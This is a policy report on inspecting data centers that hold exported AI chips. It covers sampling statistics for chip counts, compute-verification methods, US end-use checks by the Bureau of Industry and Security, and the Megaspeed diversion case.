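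Politics can distort the choice without anyone noticing. Suppose that 10 of the 30 medium sites are in a country that refuses inspectors. If the inspectorate makes its 15 visits elsewhere, each of the other 20 sites has a 75 percent chance of a visit and those 10 have none, but the annual report still shows 15 visits. To prevent this, officials can draw the sites before they ask for permission, publish the refusals and count each one against the site's score. Quotas that give every host country the same number of visits are also a poor idea. Avenhaus and Kilgour found that fixing the distribution of effort in advance can waste much of it.

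Officials may also hesitate to inspect when the suspect has a powerful ally. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states historically have not demanded special inspections of a violator with a great-power patron. They propose that computing anomalies trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. Their design is for a treaty organization, but a single state could adopt such triggers too, and its officials would then have to justify a decision not to visit.

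### What a large and a small inspectorate can cover

The same 120 sites look very different to inspectorates of different sizes. This comparison is again illustrative and assumes 80 percent detection.

| Visits a year | Large sites (10) | Medium sites (30) | Small sites (80) | Loss needed to deter a small site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 get a visit | 3 get a visit | 1 gets a visit | 100 times the gain |
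| 40 | Two visits each | 15 get a visit | 5 get a visit | 20 times the gain |
| 200 | Four visits each | Two visits each | One visit each, with 20 visits to spare | 1.25 times the gain |

Existing inspectorates vary at least as much. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or just over two per facility, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Grunewald reports in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year for everything it controls, and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. For AI chips alone, Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if larger sites get more visits. That is 840 inspections a year per million chips,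 more than half the number of checks BIS now makes for all goods. Grunewald proposes that accredited private auditors do the work for about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or roughly $3,000 a visit, which seems more realistic for a local auditor than for a team flying in from Washington.

Hiring inspectors may be harder than paying for their flights. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international arms inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI development may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Counting chips doesn't require such an engineer, but judging training records might. A small inspectorate could leave most chip counts to auditors and save its few specialists for the largest sites. With ten visits a year, it can't deter 80 small operators by inspection alone, so it would have to monitor them mainly through export records and remote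 checks. It could also work with another government that has the same concerns. If each can make ten visits and they share their findings, a single draw for all 20 would keep both teams from visiting the same data center.

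## What can inspectors establish at a data center?

Inspectors can learn a lot about a data center's hardware in a few days, but much less about what the hardware has been computing. Suppose a site's operator declares 10,000 H100 chips, eight in each of 1,250 servers. Inspectors would start with the paperwork, then count the chips, examine the building, read the records and question the staff.

### The declaration and the floor plan

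*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists the documents an operator should submit before a visit, including the export license, the end-use statement, shipping and receiving logs, an inventory with serial numbers, and a map of the racks. The operator also names the employees who will accompany the team, so that inspectors can check those employees' credentials on arrival. For a surprise visit, the operator has to keep these documents on file and up to date, because a request for new ones would reveal that inspectors were coming.

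Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests an inventory that covers ordinary processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment as well as AI chips. An operator hiding chips would then have to hide the equipment around them too. The inventory is modeled on the itemized lists of nuclear material that facilities report to the IAEA. Krawec thinks it would be hard to introduce because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists. A state that supplies chips could instead make the inventory a license condition.

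Comparing the documents can expose contradictions before anyone travels, such as a serial number that appears at two sites or a floor plan with too few racks for the declared servers. Consistent documents prove little by themselves, since the operator wrote most of them, but they commit the operator to a claim that inspectors can test. The inspecting state's own records may not help much, because, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out, BIS's license applications and export filings cover everything shipped to a buyer over the years, not what the buyer has now.

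### The chip count

The inspectors count the servers, then pick chips at random from the declared list and go to each one. If 100 of the 10,000 chips are missing, checking 294 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. The chance of finding none is the chance that all 294 happen to be among the 9,900 chips that are present:

(9,900 ÷ 10,000) × (9,899 ÷ 9,999) × … × (9,607 ÷ 9,707) ≈ 0.05

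If only 10 chips are missing, the inspectors must check about 2,590 for the same chance. At five minutes a chip, 294 checks take about 25 hours and 2,590 take about 216. The number of checks needed depends far more on the share of chips missing than on the size of the site. With 1,000 chips missing out of 100,000, 298 checks are enough.

These figures hold if the operator fixed the list before the draw, cannot predict which chips the inspectors will pick, and cannot move chips between racks or buildings during the visit. Inspectors must also recognize every gap, which is the weakest assumption because smugglers can put non-working replicas in the racks. If inspectors recognized only half the replicas, they would need about 590 checks instead of 294. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends examining labels for tampering and testing whether the equipment works. A stronger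 but slower check uses the secret cryptographic key inside each advanced chip. A working chip can use its key to answer a challenge, but a replica with a copied label cannot.

Inspectors should spread the sample over many servers. Picking 294 chips at random means opening about 265 of the 1,250 machines. Checking all eight chips in each of 37 machines, 296 chips in total, would be quicker, but if smugglers had replaced 12 whole servers with replicas, it would have only about a 30 percent chance of finding one.

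Missing chips do not prove diversion, because chips break. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, the site in the example would replace about 45 chips a year. Inspectors should therefore ask for repair records and confirm returned chips with the manufacturer. Ordinary maintenance could explain ten missing chips, so the 2,590 checks needed to find such a small loss will seldom be worth the time.

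### The building

Inspectors can read the ratings on the transformers and cooling units and work out how many chips the building could support. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1,250 of these servers, holding 10,000 chips, need about 12.5 megawatts, plus power for cooling. A site with 15 megawatts therefore cannot run 30,000 H100s at full load. Spare capacity is much weaker evidence of hidden chips, since operators often build ahead of demand. The power company's bills can show last month's use, which a meter reading during the visit does not.

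Inspectors can tell from the network cables which machines can work together. In a large training cluster, fast links connect thousands of chips so that they can share one job. Inspectors can follow these links from the switches to the racks and look for cables that run through a wall into an undeclared room. Fast links do not prove that a site trains models, because a large model may need several connected servers to answer users. Slow links are better evidence that a site is not used for large-scale training, since they make such training inefficient.

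Inspectors search for undeclared rooms by comparing the building's outside dimensions with the floor plan and following the power lines and cooling pipes to where they end. An operator may refuse to open a room that holds, for example, a bank's servers. Chemical weapons inspectors handle such refusals through managed access, in which the host may cover equipment or restrict entry to protect unrelated secrets but must help the inspectors answer their question in another way. At a data center, inspectors could check the room's power supply from outside the room. If it provides 50 kilowatts, the room can run at most five servers of the declared type, which contain 40 chips in total.

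That answer is good enough for inspectors looking for a hidden cluster, but it doesn't help them find stolen model weights, which fit on a few storage drives.

Even a thorough search of a data center may not find missing chips, because they may be in another building. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program partly because it relied on inspecting individual facilities. The agency later began to consider a wider range of information about each country. Krawec writes that analysts now compare what the state declares with what inspectors find and with other sources, such as news reports and trade data.

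### Records and interviews

Data centers use scheduling software to assign jobs to chips, and the software logs which account used which chips and when. Inspectors can begin by checking whether the logged hours add up to the total available. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the logged jobs, repairs and idle time add up to 6.5 million, the operator has to explain the other 700,000, equivalent to about 970 chips running all month.

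An operator can also falsify the logs, as Wasil and colleagues warn. Inspectors should compare them with records that others keep, such as the power company's meter data or customers' payments. This makes a false log harder to sustain, but even matching records do not show what a customer's job did.

To identify customers, inspectors compare account records with contracts and with any list the operator gave the licensing authority. For example, the January 2026 Federal Register rule on H200-class chips requires applicants to list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is based there. Inspectors can look for users missing from the list, though a shell company may still hide the real customer.

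Operators will want to keep customers' names private. They could replace the names with codes and name only customers who use more than an agreed amount of compute. This protects small customers, but a large one could stay below the limit by opening several accounts. Someone, perhaps an auditor who may see the names but not take them away, would have to check that different codes stand for different customers. Customers can also divide their work among several cloud companies, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that the companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

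Inspectors should interview technicians, guards and electricians as well as managers, and do so separately. Experts disagree about how useful such interviews are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective for many kinds of claims. Harack and colleagues consider evidence from personnel too unreliable to support an agreement on its own. Interviews are more likely to expose a violation that involves many people. Removing a dozen servers takes technicians, guards and a driver, and one of them may contradict the others, but a single administrator may be able to falsify a job log. Employees who fear their own government may also lie or say nothing, even if they disapprove of what the operator is doing.

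### Seals, cameras and the report

Before leaving, inspectors can put numbered seals on racks and install cameras. An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the rack since the last visit. But technicians replacing 45 chips a year would have to break a seal almost every week, so the operator would need to film each repair and keep the old parts. Cameras pointed at doors and loading bays instead of screens can record equipment leaving while protecting customers' data.

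Scher and Thiergart think states could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if they had access. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* warns against relying on seals alone, because a highly capable opponent may find a way around any protection against tampering. Cankaya's design therefore also requires guards or continuous monitoring and random inspections. Even perfect seals and cameras would show only that the chips had stayed in place.

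The report lists the chips the team checked, any discrepancies, the operator's explanations and the next steps. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also calls for photographs marked with the time and location. The operator could blank out trade secrets in the copies that leave the building, provided that the originals stay at the site under both sides' seals in case of a dispute.

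If inspectors find a discrepancy, they should return at short notice and check the same racks again, along with a new random sample. Otherwise the operator could fix only the racks they had already checked.

### From counting chips to checking their use

Inspectors can't tell from a chip's serial number whether it is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one, so they also need evidence about the computation. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of such evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

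Researchers disagree about when states could rely on this evidence, partly because they assume different opponents and levels of effort. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs and interviews could start with little preparation, but expect operators to find ways around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research, although physical access could often replace missing technology. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, but they assume five years of serious effort. All three reports focus on rival governments, which would be harder to check than a company that wants to keep its chip supply and has no help from its government.

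**Sensors.** Training and inference use electricity in different patterns. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A statistical model trained on the current pattern of declared work raised an alarm when the current departed from it. The model detected all 188 test episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

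The method depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed the best-disguised training run completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors therefore have to be present when the operator makes the recording. They also have to come back on other days, because a monitor that relied on recordings from a single session wrongly flagged 29 percent of one kind of declared work on other days. The inspectors should also run disguised training themselves to test whether the alarm goes off.

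An alarm means only that the chip did not match its declaration. The cause could be training, a scientific simulation or a mistake in the declaration. Kimpson tested one chip with a small model of 168 million parameters, and did not test operators who adapted their disguises to the detector. A site with 10,000 chips and hundreds of customers would be a much harder test. Earlier programs that learned to recognize training directly were 97 to 98 percent accurate, but detection fell as low as 43 percent against a disguise that was not in their training data.

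**Network taps.** A tap is a device that copies network traffic. Cankaya's design, like the method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, uses taps to give the inspecting state only hashes of the traffic, while the operator keeps the data. The inspecting state later picks random parts of the record, and the operator enters the matching data into computers at the site that have no outside connection. These computers rerun the work and release only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether the job used an approved model.

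With this kind of on-site analysis, confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. But inspectors can ask only the questions that both sides agreed on beforehand. If they notice something odd, they cannot take the data away to show a specialist. A mismatch may come from a software fault, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how much more the operator must disclose at each stage of an investigation.

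An operator may suspect inspectors of using their monitoring devices to steal its models, and the inspectors may suspect the operator of supplying devices that hide violations. Examining the devices cannot resolve these suspicions because, as Harack and colleagues note, nobody can verify the entire structure of a modern chip without destroying it. Cankaya therefore proposes that several simple devices from different suppliers compute the same hash, so that both sides can compare the results. The devices should cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware they monitor, and ideally less than 1 percent. The design is still a working draft. Harack and colleagues think that engineers could develop and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside the chips would take several years to spread.

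**Rerunning sampled work.** Developers usually save copies of a model during training. Inspectors can take one saved copy, rerun the next stretch of training with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. A match is good evidence that the developer used the declared code and data for that stretch. Only three of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include rerunning, perhaps because it requires machines that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

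As with the chip count, inspectors can check a random sample. If the operator divides a run into 10,000 equal stretches and falsifies 100, rerunning 294 at random gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one and takes about 3 percent of the original compute. For a run that used 10,000 chips for 90 days, inspectors would need nearly 300 similar chips for another 90 days, or fewer chips for longer. Results can vary slightly between machines even if the operator is honest, so the comparison has to allow for small differences. A cheater might also design code and data that pass a partial rerun, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Rerunning only tests recorded jobs, so inspectors also have to account for the remaining chip-hours to find unrecorded ones.

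### Training sites

At a training site, inspectors want to know how large a run was and what kind of model it produced. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calculates the size from four figures:

FLOP = peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of use × number of chips

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If 10,000 of them run for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak, the total is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the estimate for the most powerful systems of 2024. Inspectors can check the number of chips and the duration fairly easily, but the share of the peak is easier to dispute. An operator who claimed 10 percent would report less than 10^25 FLOP for the same run. Inspectors can use power records to estimate the share, because busy chips use more electricity, but the estimate is only approximate.

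By the same calculation, if inspectors can account for 95 percent of the chip-hours, the other 5 percent could have provided about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the 10^24 at which Trager and colleagues would require a license. A developer can also divide a run among several data centers, so one site's records may cover only part of the compute used to train the model.

Reruns can help establish what kind of run it was, because the inspectors use the actual code and data. A person or program still has to examine the data to find out whether it included, for example, dangerous biological research. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly checked computing facility where software could do this without showing the data to either side. The inspecting state could also keep its test questions secret so that the developer could not prepare for them. But when neither side can look at the material,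 it is hard to tell whether the test worked properly.

### Deployment sites

At a deployment site, which may serve thousands of customers, inspectors want to know which model is running, who uses it and whether the required safeguards are on. They can start by comparing a hash of the weights on the servers with the hash of the model that passed the required tests. If the hashes match, the approved model is on those servers, but a different model might be answering users. To check which model is answering, inspectors can run a random sample of recorded questions through the approved model and see whether it gives the recorded answers. They should do this on isolated machines at the site because the questions may contain medical details or company secrets.

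Model tests need similar protection. Scher and Thiergart suggested using confidential computing, a security feature of some AI chips. It can restrict a protected part of the machine to code that both sides have approved, and hide the developer's weights from the inspectors and the inspectors' test questions from the developer. They expected simple versions to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist attacks by a powerful state.

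A developer can easily switch on safeguards for a visit, so inspectors should also send test requests through ordinary customer accounts at unpredictable times. Account records can show who is paying for the service, but a customer may resell access to someone else. None of these checks covers copies of the model running elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in one well-guarded data center and monitoring it closely, which is practical only if the developer is willing to serve all its users from there.

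If the rules allow inference but forbid training at a site, inspectors could check physical limits instead of individual jobs. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text answers but not the much larger data flows of distributed training. This design seems feasible with small changes to existing technology, and checking it requires no access to the operator's code. It would not stop the operator from using the site to generate text for training a model elsewhere.

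*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would also allow limits on chips' speed and numerical precision. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or an approved monitoring system would confirm that they stayed off. Verifying that a chip is off is much easier than verifying how it is used, but few operators would accept a shutdown without a treaty.

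### Video visits and private auditors

A state that has few inspectors can replace some visits with remote checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates how well several methods would detect violations, but the ratings are judgments rather than test results.

| Method | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | It takes a lot of labor, and replicas may fool a careless team |
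| Fixed cameras | Medium | The operator may replace the picture with a false one |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | The operator's staff hold the camera |
| Return of randomly chosen chips | High | It gives no evidence of how the operator uses the chips |
| Export documents alone | Low | Companies can forge documents |

During a video tour, an auditor tells the operator's staff where to go, which rack to open and which serial numbers to show. Unexpected instructions, such as holding up a code that the auditor has just sent, make it harder for the operator to pass off a recording or AI-generated video as live. Fixed cameras can record continuously, and each should be in view of another so that anyone who tampers with one is recorded. But an inspector on site can pull on a cable, feel whether a server is warm and notice a door that the camera never showed, so video is better for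 following up an earlier visit than for a first inspection.

Chip returns don't require a site visit. The inspecting state picks serial numbers at random, and the operator has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate for checking. A request for 30 chips would have about a 26 percent chance of including at least one of the 100 missing from the example site, and four such requests a year would raise the chance to about 70 percent. The embassy or consulate would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a replica.

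Private auditors could make many more visits than government inspectors. Grunewald suggests that accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS and TÜV, manufacturers or new specialist firms could apply to BIS for accreditation. BIS would also approve the auditors' inspection plans and penalize auditors that did not carry out their plans. It would need three people for two to five months to set up the program, and a staff of 6 to 14 to run it.

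Auditors would see more valuable secrets when evaluating training records than when counting chips. An operator may trust a private auditing firm more than a foreign government, but will worry if the firm also works for the operator's competitors.

Because importers pay for the reports, BIS could assign auditors at random and repeat some of their inspections to keep the reports candid. It could also have a local private auditor take a video camera through the site while a government specialist watches remotely, chooses which racks to inspect and asks the questions.

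## What have US checks on exported AI chips found?

American officials already visit foreign companies that hold exported AI chips, but the government has published little about what they find. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes these end-use checks for every kind of product it controls, and its annual total does not show how many concerned AI chips. The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips. Officials visited the company at least twice and left with suspicions that they have not publicly proved or withdrawn.

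### How an end-use check works

BIS makes some checks before an export and most afterwards. In a pre-license check, officials check whether a foreign buyer is genuine and reliable before BIS decides on the license. In a post-shipment verification, they check whether the buyer received the goods and is using them lawfully. They can do this even if the export needed no license, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*.

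Export control officers, who are Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) special agents posted at American embassies and consulates, make most of the visits. BIS's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven posts: two each in Beijing and Frankfurt, and one each in Hong Kong, Taipei, New Delhi, Singapore, Dubai, Istanbul and Helsinki. The officer in Singapore also covers Malaysia and Australia.

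BIS analysts choose the visits by searching shipping records, licenses and intelligence reports for risky exports. They notify the foreign government, the company or both, and try to get the license, invoice, waybill and product description from the exporter. At the site, the officer looks for the goods, asks how the company uses them and collects evidence. The officer then recommends one of three ratings, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026). "Favorable" means full compliance, and "unfavorable" means signs of a violation, such as diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company had disappeared or would not cooperate. A supervisor who was not on the visit decides the final rating.

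The company and the host government must both allow the visit, as with any inspection abroad. Some governments also schedule it, and some send their own officers, as Singapore did with Megaspeed.

### What happens when a check fails

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put a company on its Unverified List if it cannot confirm that the company is legitimate and reliable. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) gives several possible reasons. The visiting officer may not find the company at its address, the host government may not schedule the visit, or the company may be unable to produce the goods or explain where they went. A listed company can no longer receive goods under license exceptions, which allow some controlled exports without an individual license. For goods that need no license, the exporter must get a written statement from the company before shipping.

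Since October 2022, companies have faced two 60-day deadlines. If BIS cannot complete a check within 60 days of requesting one, it puts the company on the Unverified List, according to HSF Kramer's *BIS implements sweeping new export controls targeting China* (2022). If the host government blocks the check for another 60 days, BIS begins moving the company to the Entity List, according to Diaz Trade Law's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*. A committee of several departments adds companies to the Entity List by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote.

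A company can therefore lose access to American goods because its government blocks inspections, even if the company would welcome them. This gives the company a reason to press its government to cooperate.

BIS has used the Unverified List less often than these rules suggest. In fiscal year 2023, it could not complete 65 checks related to Russia and Belarus, and only 8 of them led to a listing. In one case, a company had no premises at its supposed Hong Kong address and did not respond to BIS. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

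### How many checks BIS makes

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before export. Export control officers made about 88 percent of the checks, or roughly 1,620. The year before, they made more than 1,400 in 60 countries, according to a bill on congress.wiki.

BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If 12 officers did all the checks, each made about 135 in the year, or more than two a week, along with their other duties. At that rate, an officer has time to confirm that a machine is in a laboratory, but not to spend several days counting chips in a large data center.

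The number of officials abroad has since grown. In July 2026 the head of BIS asked Congress for money to raise the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). This count may include posts other than export control officers. Kessler described BIS's enforcement resources as "spread too thin".

More officers will help only if BIS sends them to the right places. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight analysts who chose the Russia and Belarus checks and found that their methods differed. One searched the past 12 months of exports, while another went back five years. None did a risk assessment, and most did not know or use BIS's guide to selecting high-risk exports.

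The auditors also examined the files of 157 checks. For 111 of them, analysts had not put the supporting documents into the case system, and for seven checks they could not find any documents, including the officer's trip report. Poor records would be a particular problem with AI chips, because an officer rechecking a data center needs to know which serial numbers a colleague saw last time.

BIS replied that almost 20 percent of these checks had ended with an unfavorable or unverified rating, which it took as a sign that they worked. But only 38 of the 676 checks found signs of a violation, and 94 were unverified. BIS also refused to estimate how many high-risk exports it should check, arguing that a target would encourage officers to rush. That worry is reasonable, but without the estimate Congress cannot tell whether 65 officials would be enough.

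### Checks in China

American officers have had trouble getting access in China for years. A former Commerce official told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that China's commerce ministry sometimes gave them only half a day for a check. China allowed no checks for more than two years before October 2022. BIS then introduced the 60-day deadlines and put 31 Chinese organizations on the Unverified List, including the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies. In the following year, BIS completed more than 130 checks in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

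The threat of losing American goods probably helped improve China's cooperation, as a similar threat did with Chinese audit firms. But China was also ending its pandemic lockdowns at the time, and an American official said cooperation had improved since then, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024).

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) gives yearly figures for post-shipment verifications in mainland China and Hong Kong:

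| Fiscal year | Exports | Verifications | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | About 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | About 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | About 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | About 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | About 10,300 |

The figures cover Hong Kong and include visits that BIS approved but never made, which may be why they are not zero for the years when China allowed no checks. The low rate of checks looks worse than it is, because most exports are harmless and many are outside BIS's authority. The audit does not give the share of AI chip shipments that BIS checked, which would be more useful.

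The auditors also found that 99 of the 642 verifications were still open in BIS's system months or years later. Officers had never carried out 23 of these. The other 76 had passed BIS's deadlines for closing a case, and half of those had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with an unsatisfactory result, analysts had not put the Chinese company on the internal watch list that BIS uses to screen license applications. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS disputed the conclusion that its enforcement in China was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement, but it agreed to monitor the checks more closely.

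These weaknesses now matter more for AI. At a congressional hearing in July 2026, the US government confirmed for the first time that Nvidia had begun shipping H200 chips to China, according to Legis1. BIS may therefore have to check advanced AI chips in China, where its officers depend most on the host government's goodwill.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed began in 2023 as a spin-off from the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. It bought its Nvidia chips in several batches and supplied them to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN, which summarized a *New York Times* investigation.

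The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity. That September, American officials visited a Malaysian data center run by a Megaspeed subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and saw some chips still in boxes. They suspected the chips might be going to China, but had no firm proof.

In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials did an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025*. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. By October, Singapore's police were also investigating whether Megaspeed had broken local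 law.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025, it said that inspections and reviews by American and Malaysian authorities and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit chip transfers. On November 12, 2026, it announced that it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*.

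Four days later, the Commerce and Justice Departments issued a joint statement confirming the 2024 inquiry, the request for Nvidia's records and the June 2025 check. They announced no charges against Megaspeed (Legal 500, *The Megaspeed Investigation*, 2026). They said 17 defendants faced charges in six separate chip-smuggling investigations.

On November 23, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and several linked companies on the Entity List, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). They included Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Singapore subsidiary of China's Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing an error and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Senators from both parties criticized the department for taking 17 months after the check to act.

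A former White House official argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips because the department had left out a designation that covers chips made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees because a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips. Either way, the listing mainly affects what Megaspeed can buy in the future and does not show where the chips from 2024 are.

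### What the visits could and could not settle

An officer who opens a box and reads a chip's serial number can establish that the chip is in the building that day. A smuggler might keep chips packed to ship them on, but an honest operator might also keep them packed while waiting for racks or power. To find out whether any chips were missing, the officials needed a list of what Megaspeed had bought. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records eight months after the Malaysian visit, so the officials may not have had a full list when they saw the boxes.

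Officials cannot tell from one visit whether the chips moved afterwards. They would have to return and look for the same serial numbers. The June 2025 check may not have included such a search. Singaporean officers took part, so it probably happened in Singapore, but the data centers were in Malaysia and Indonesia. Agents can learn a lot from records and an interview at a head office, but they cannot count chips that are in another country.

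Megaspeed's census could help if the law firm compares every serial number with Nvidia's sales records and lets investigators repeat part of the count. But Megaspeed is paying for the census, and it would only show where the chips are now, more than two years after the officials saw the boxes.

**Ownership and control.** Nvidia said it had confirmed that Megaspeed was headquartered in Singapore and had no Chinese shareholders. But a company can have other ties to China. In 2024 Apex lent money to Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in the article on the blacklisting. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of that year.

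Such loans are common and don't make the lender an owner, but an Alibaba subsidiary would have a claim on the business that held the chips if Speedmatrix failed to repay. Inspectors would have had to read the loan documents or corporate filings to discover this, because neither a walk through the data center nor a list of shareholders would have revealed it.

Singapore's investigation also raised questions about who ran Megaspeed. The police warned the former chief executive for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down the executive's role at the company. They also investigated suspected false declarations about server purchases but did not find enough evidence of an offense. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

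A Chinese company could have rented Megaspeed's chips and used them remotely, without moving any. As UDN notes, this was not necessarily illegal, although Megaspeed might have broken American rules if it was acting on behalf of Chinese companies. Since November 2026, suppliers have needed a license if they know a data center will provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

Megaspeed's statement that inspectors found no illicit transfers could be true even if much of the computing was for Chinese customers. An officer who found every chip in its rack and running would have had no missing chips to report, but would have needed customer records to learn who was using the chips. The legal significance of those records would have depended on when the use took place.

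### Seller, host and US checks as evidence

Nvidia has some advantages over a government inspector. It knows what it sold, can recognize its own products and can stop selling to a customer without proving anything in court. But it makes money from its customers, so its statement that it found no evidence of diversion at Megaspeed deserves less weight than the same finding from someone with no financial interest in the result.

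Other inspections by sellers have failed. In 2024, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia to look into how its chips were reaching China, and Nvidia asked the server makers Dell and Super Micro to make spot checks in Southeast Asia. Five people involved in smuggling said they got past Super Micro's inspections, and some smugglers used falsified serial numbers, according to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*.

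In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro and two others with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to China through Southeast Asian front companies. The charges are unproven, but they show why a government might not want to rely only on a seller's inspectors.

The host state has police powers that neither Nvidia nor BIS has abroad. Its officers can obtain documents, question people under local law and return without a visa. Singapore has disclosed more about who controlled Megaspeed than the joint American statement did. But its police investigate offenses under Singaporean law, and a transfer that breaks American export rules may not be a crime there. A host may also want to protect its data center industry. Malaysia's findings are hard to assess because the main account of them comes from Megaspeed, an interested party.

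American officials have the strongest reason to look for violations of American rules, and they can compare what they see with intelligence and the seller's records. But they have few officers and need the host's consent. During a criminal investigation, they usually keep their evidence secret, so outsiders may not learn the result of a visit for years. Political pressure can also affect them. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the Megaspeed case.

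Checks by Nvidia, Malaysia and the United States that all found no diversion would be reassuring only if they had used different evidence, because three teams that follow the same manager to the same racks can make the same mistake. A joint visit could be more reliable than three separate ones if the seller provided the serial numbers, American officials chose the racks and local police could open any locked room. American agents and Singaporean officers carried out the June 2025 check together, a month after the Commerce Department had asked for Nvidia's records, but the departments have not said whether the agents counted any chips.

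### What Malaysia can add

Malaysia has begun to do more of the checking itself. In July 2025 it announced that it would require traders to have a permit to move high-performance American AI chips through the country. The United States had been pressing Malaysia to tighten its controls, and Malaysian officials were looking into reports that a Chinese company was training AI models there on Nvidia chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS Official* quotes a lawyer who speculated that the United States might ease its own restrictions in return. Instead, the American rule of November 2026 listed Malaysia as one of five high-risk countries.

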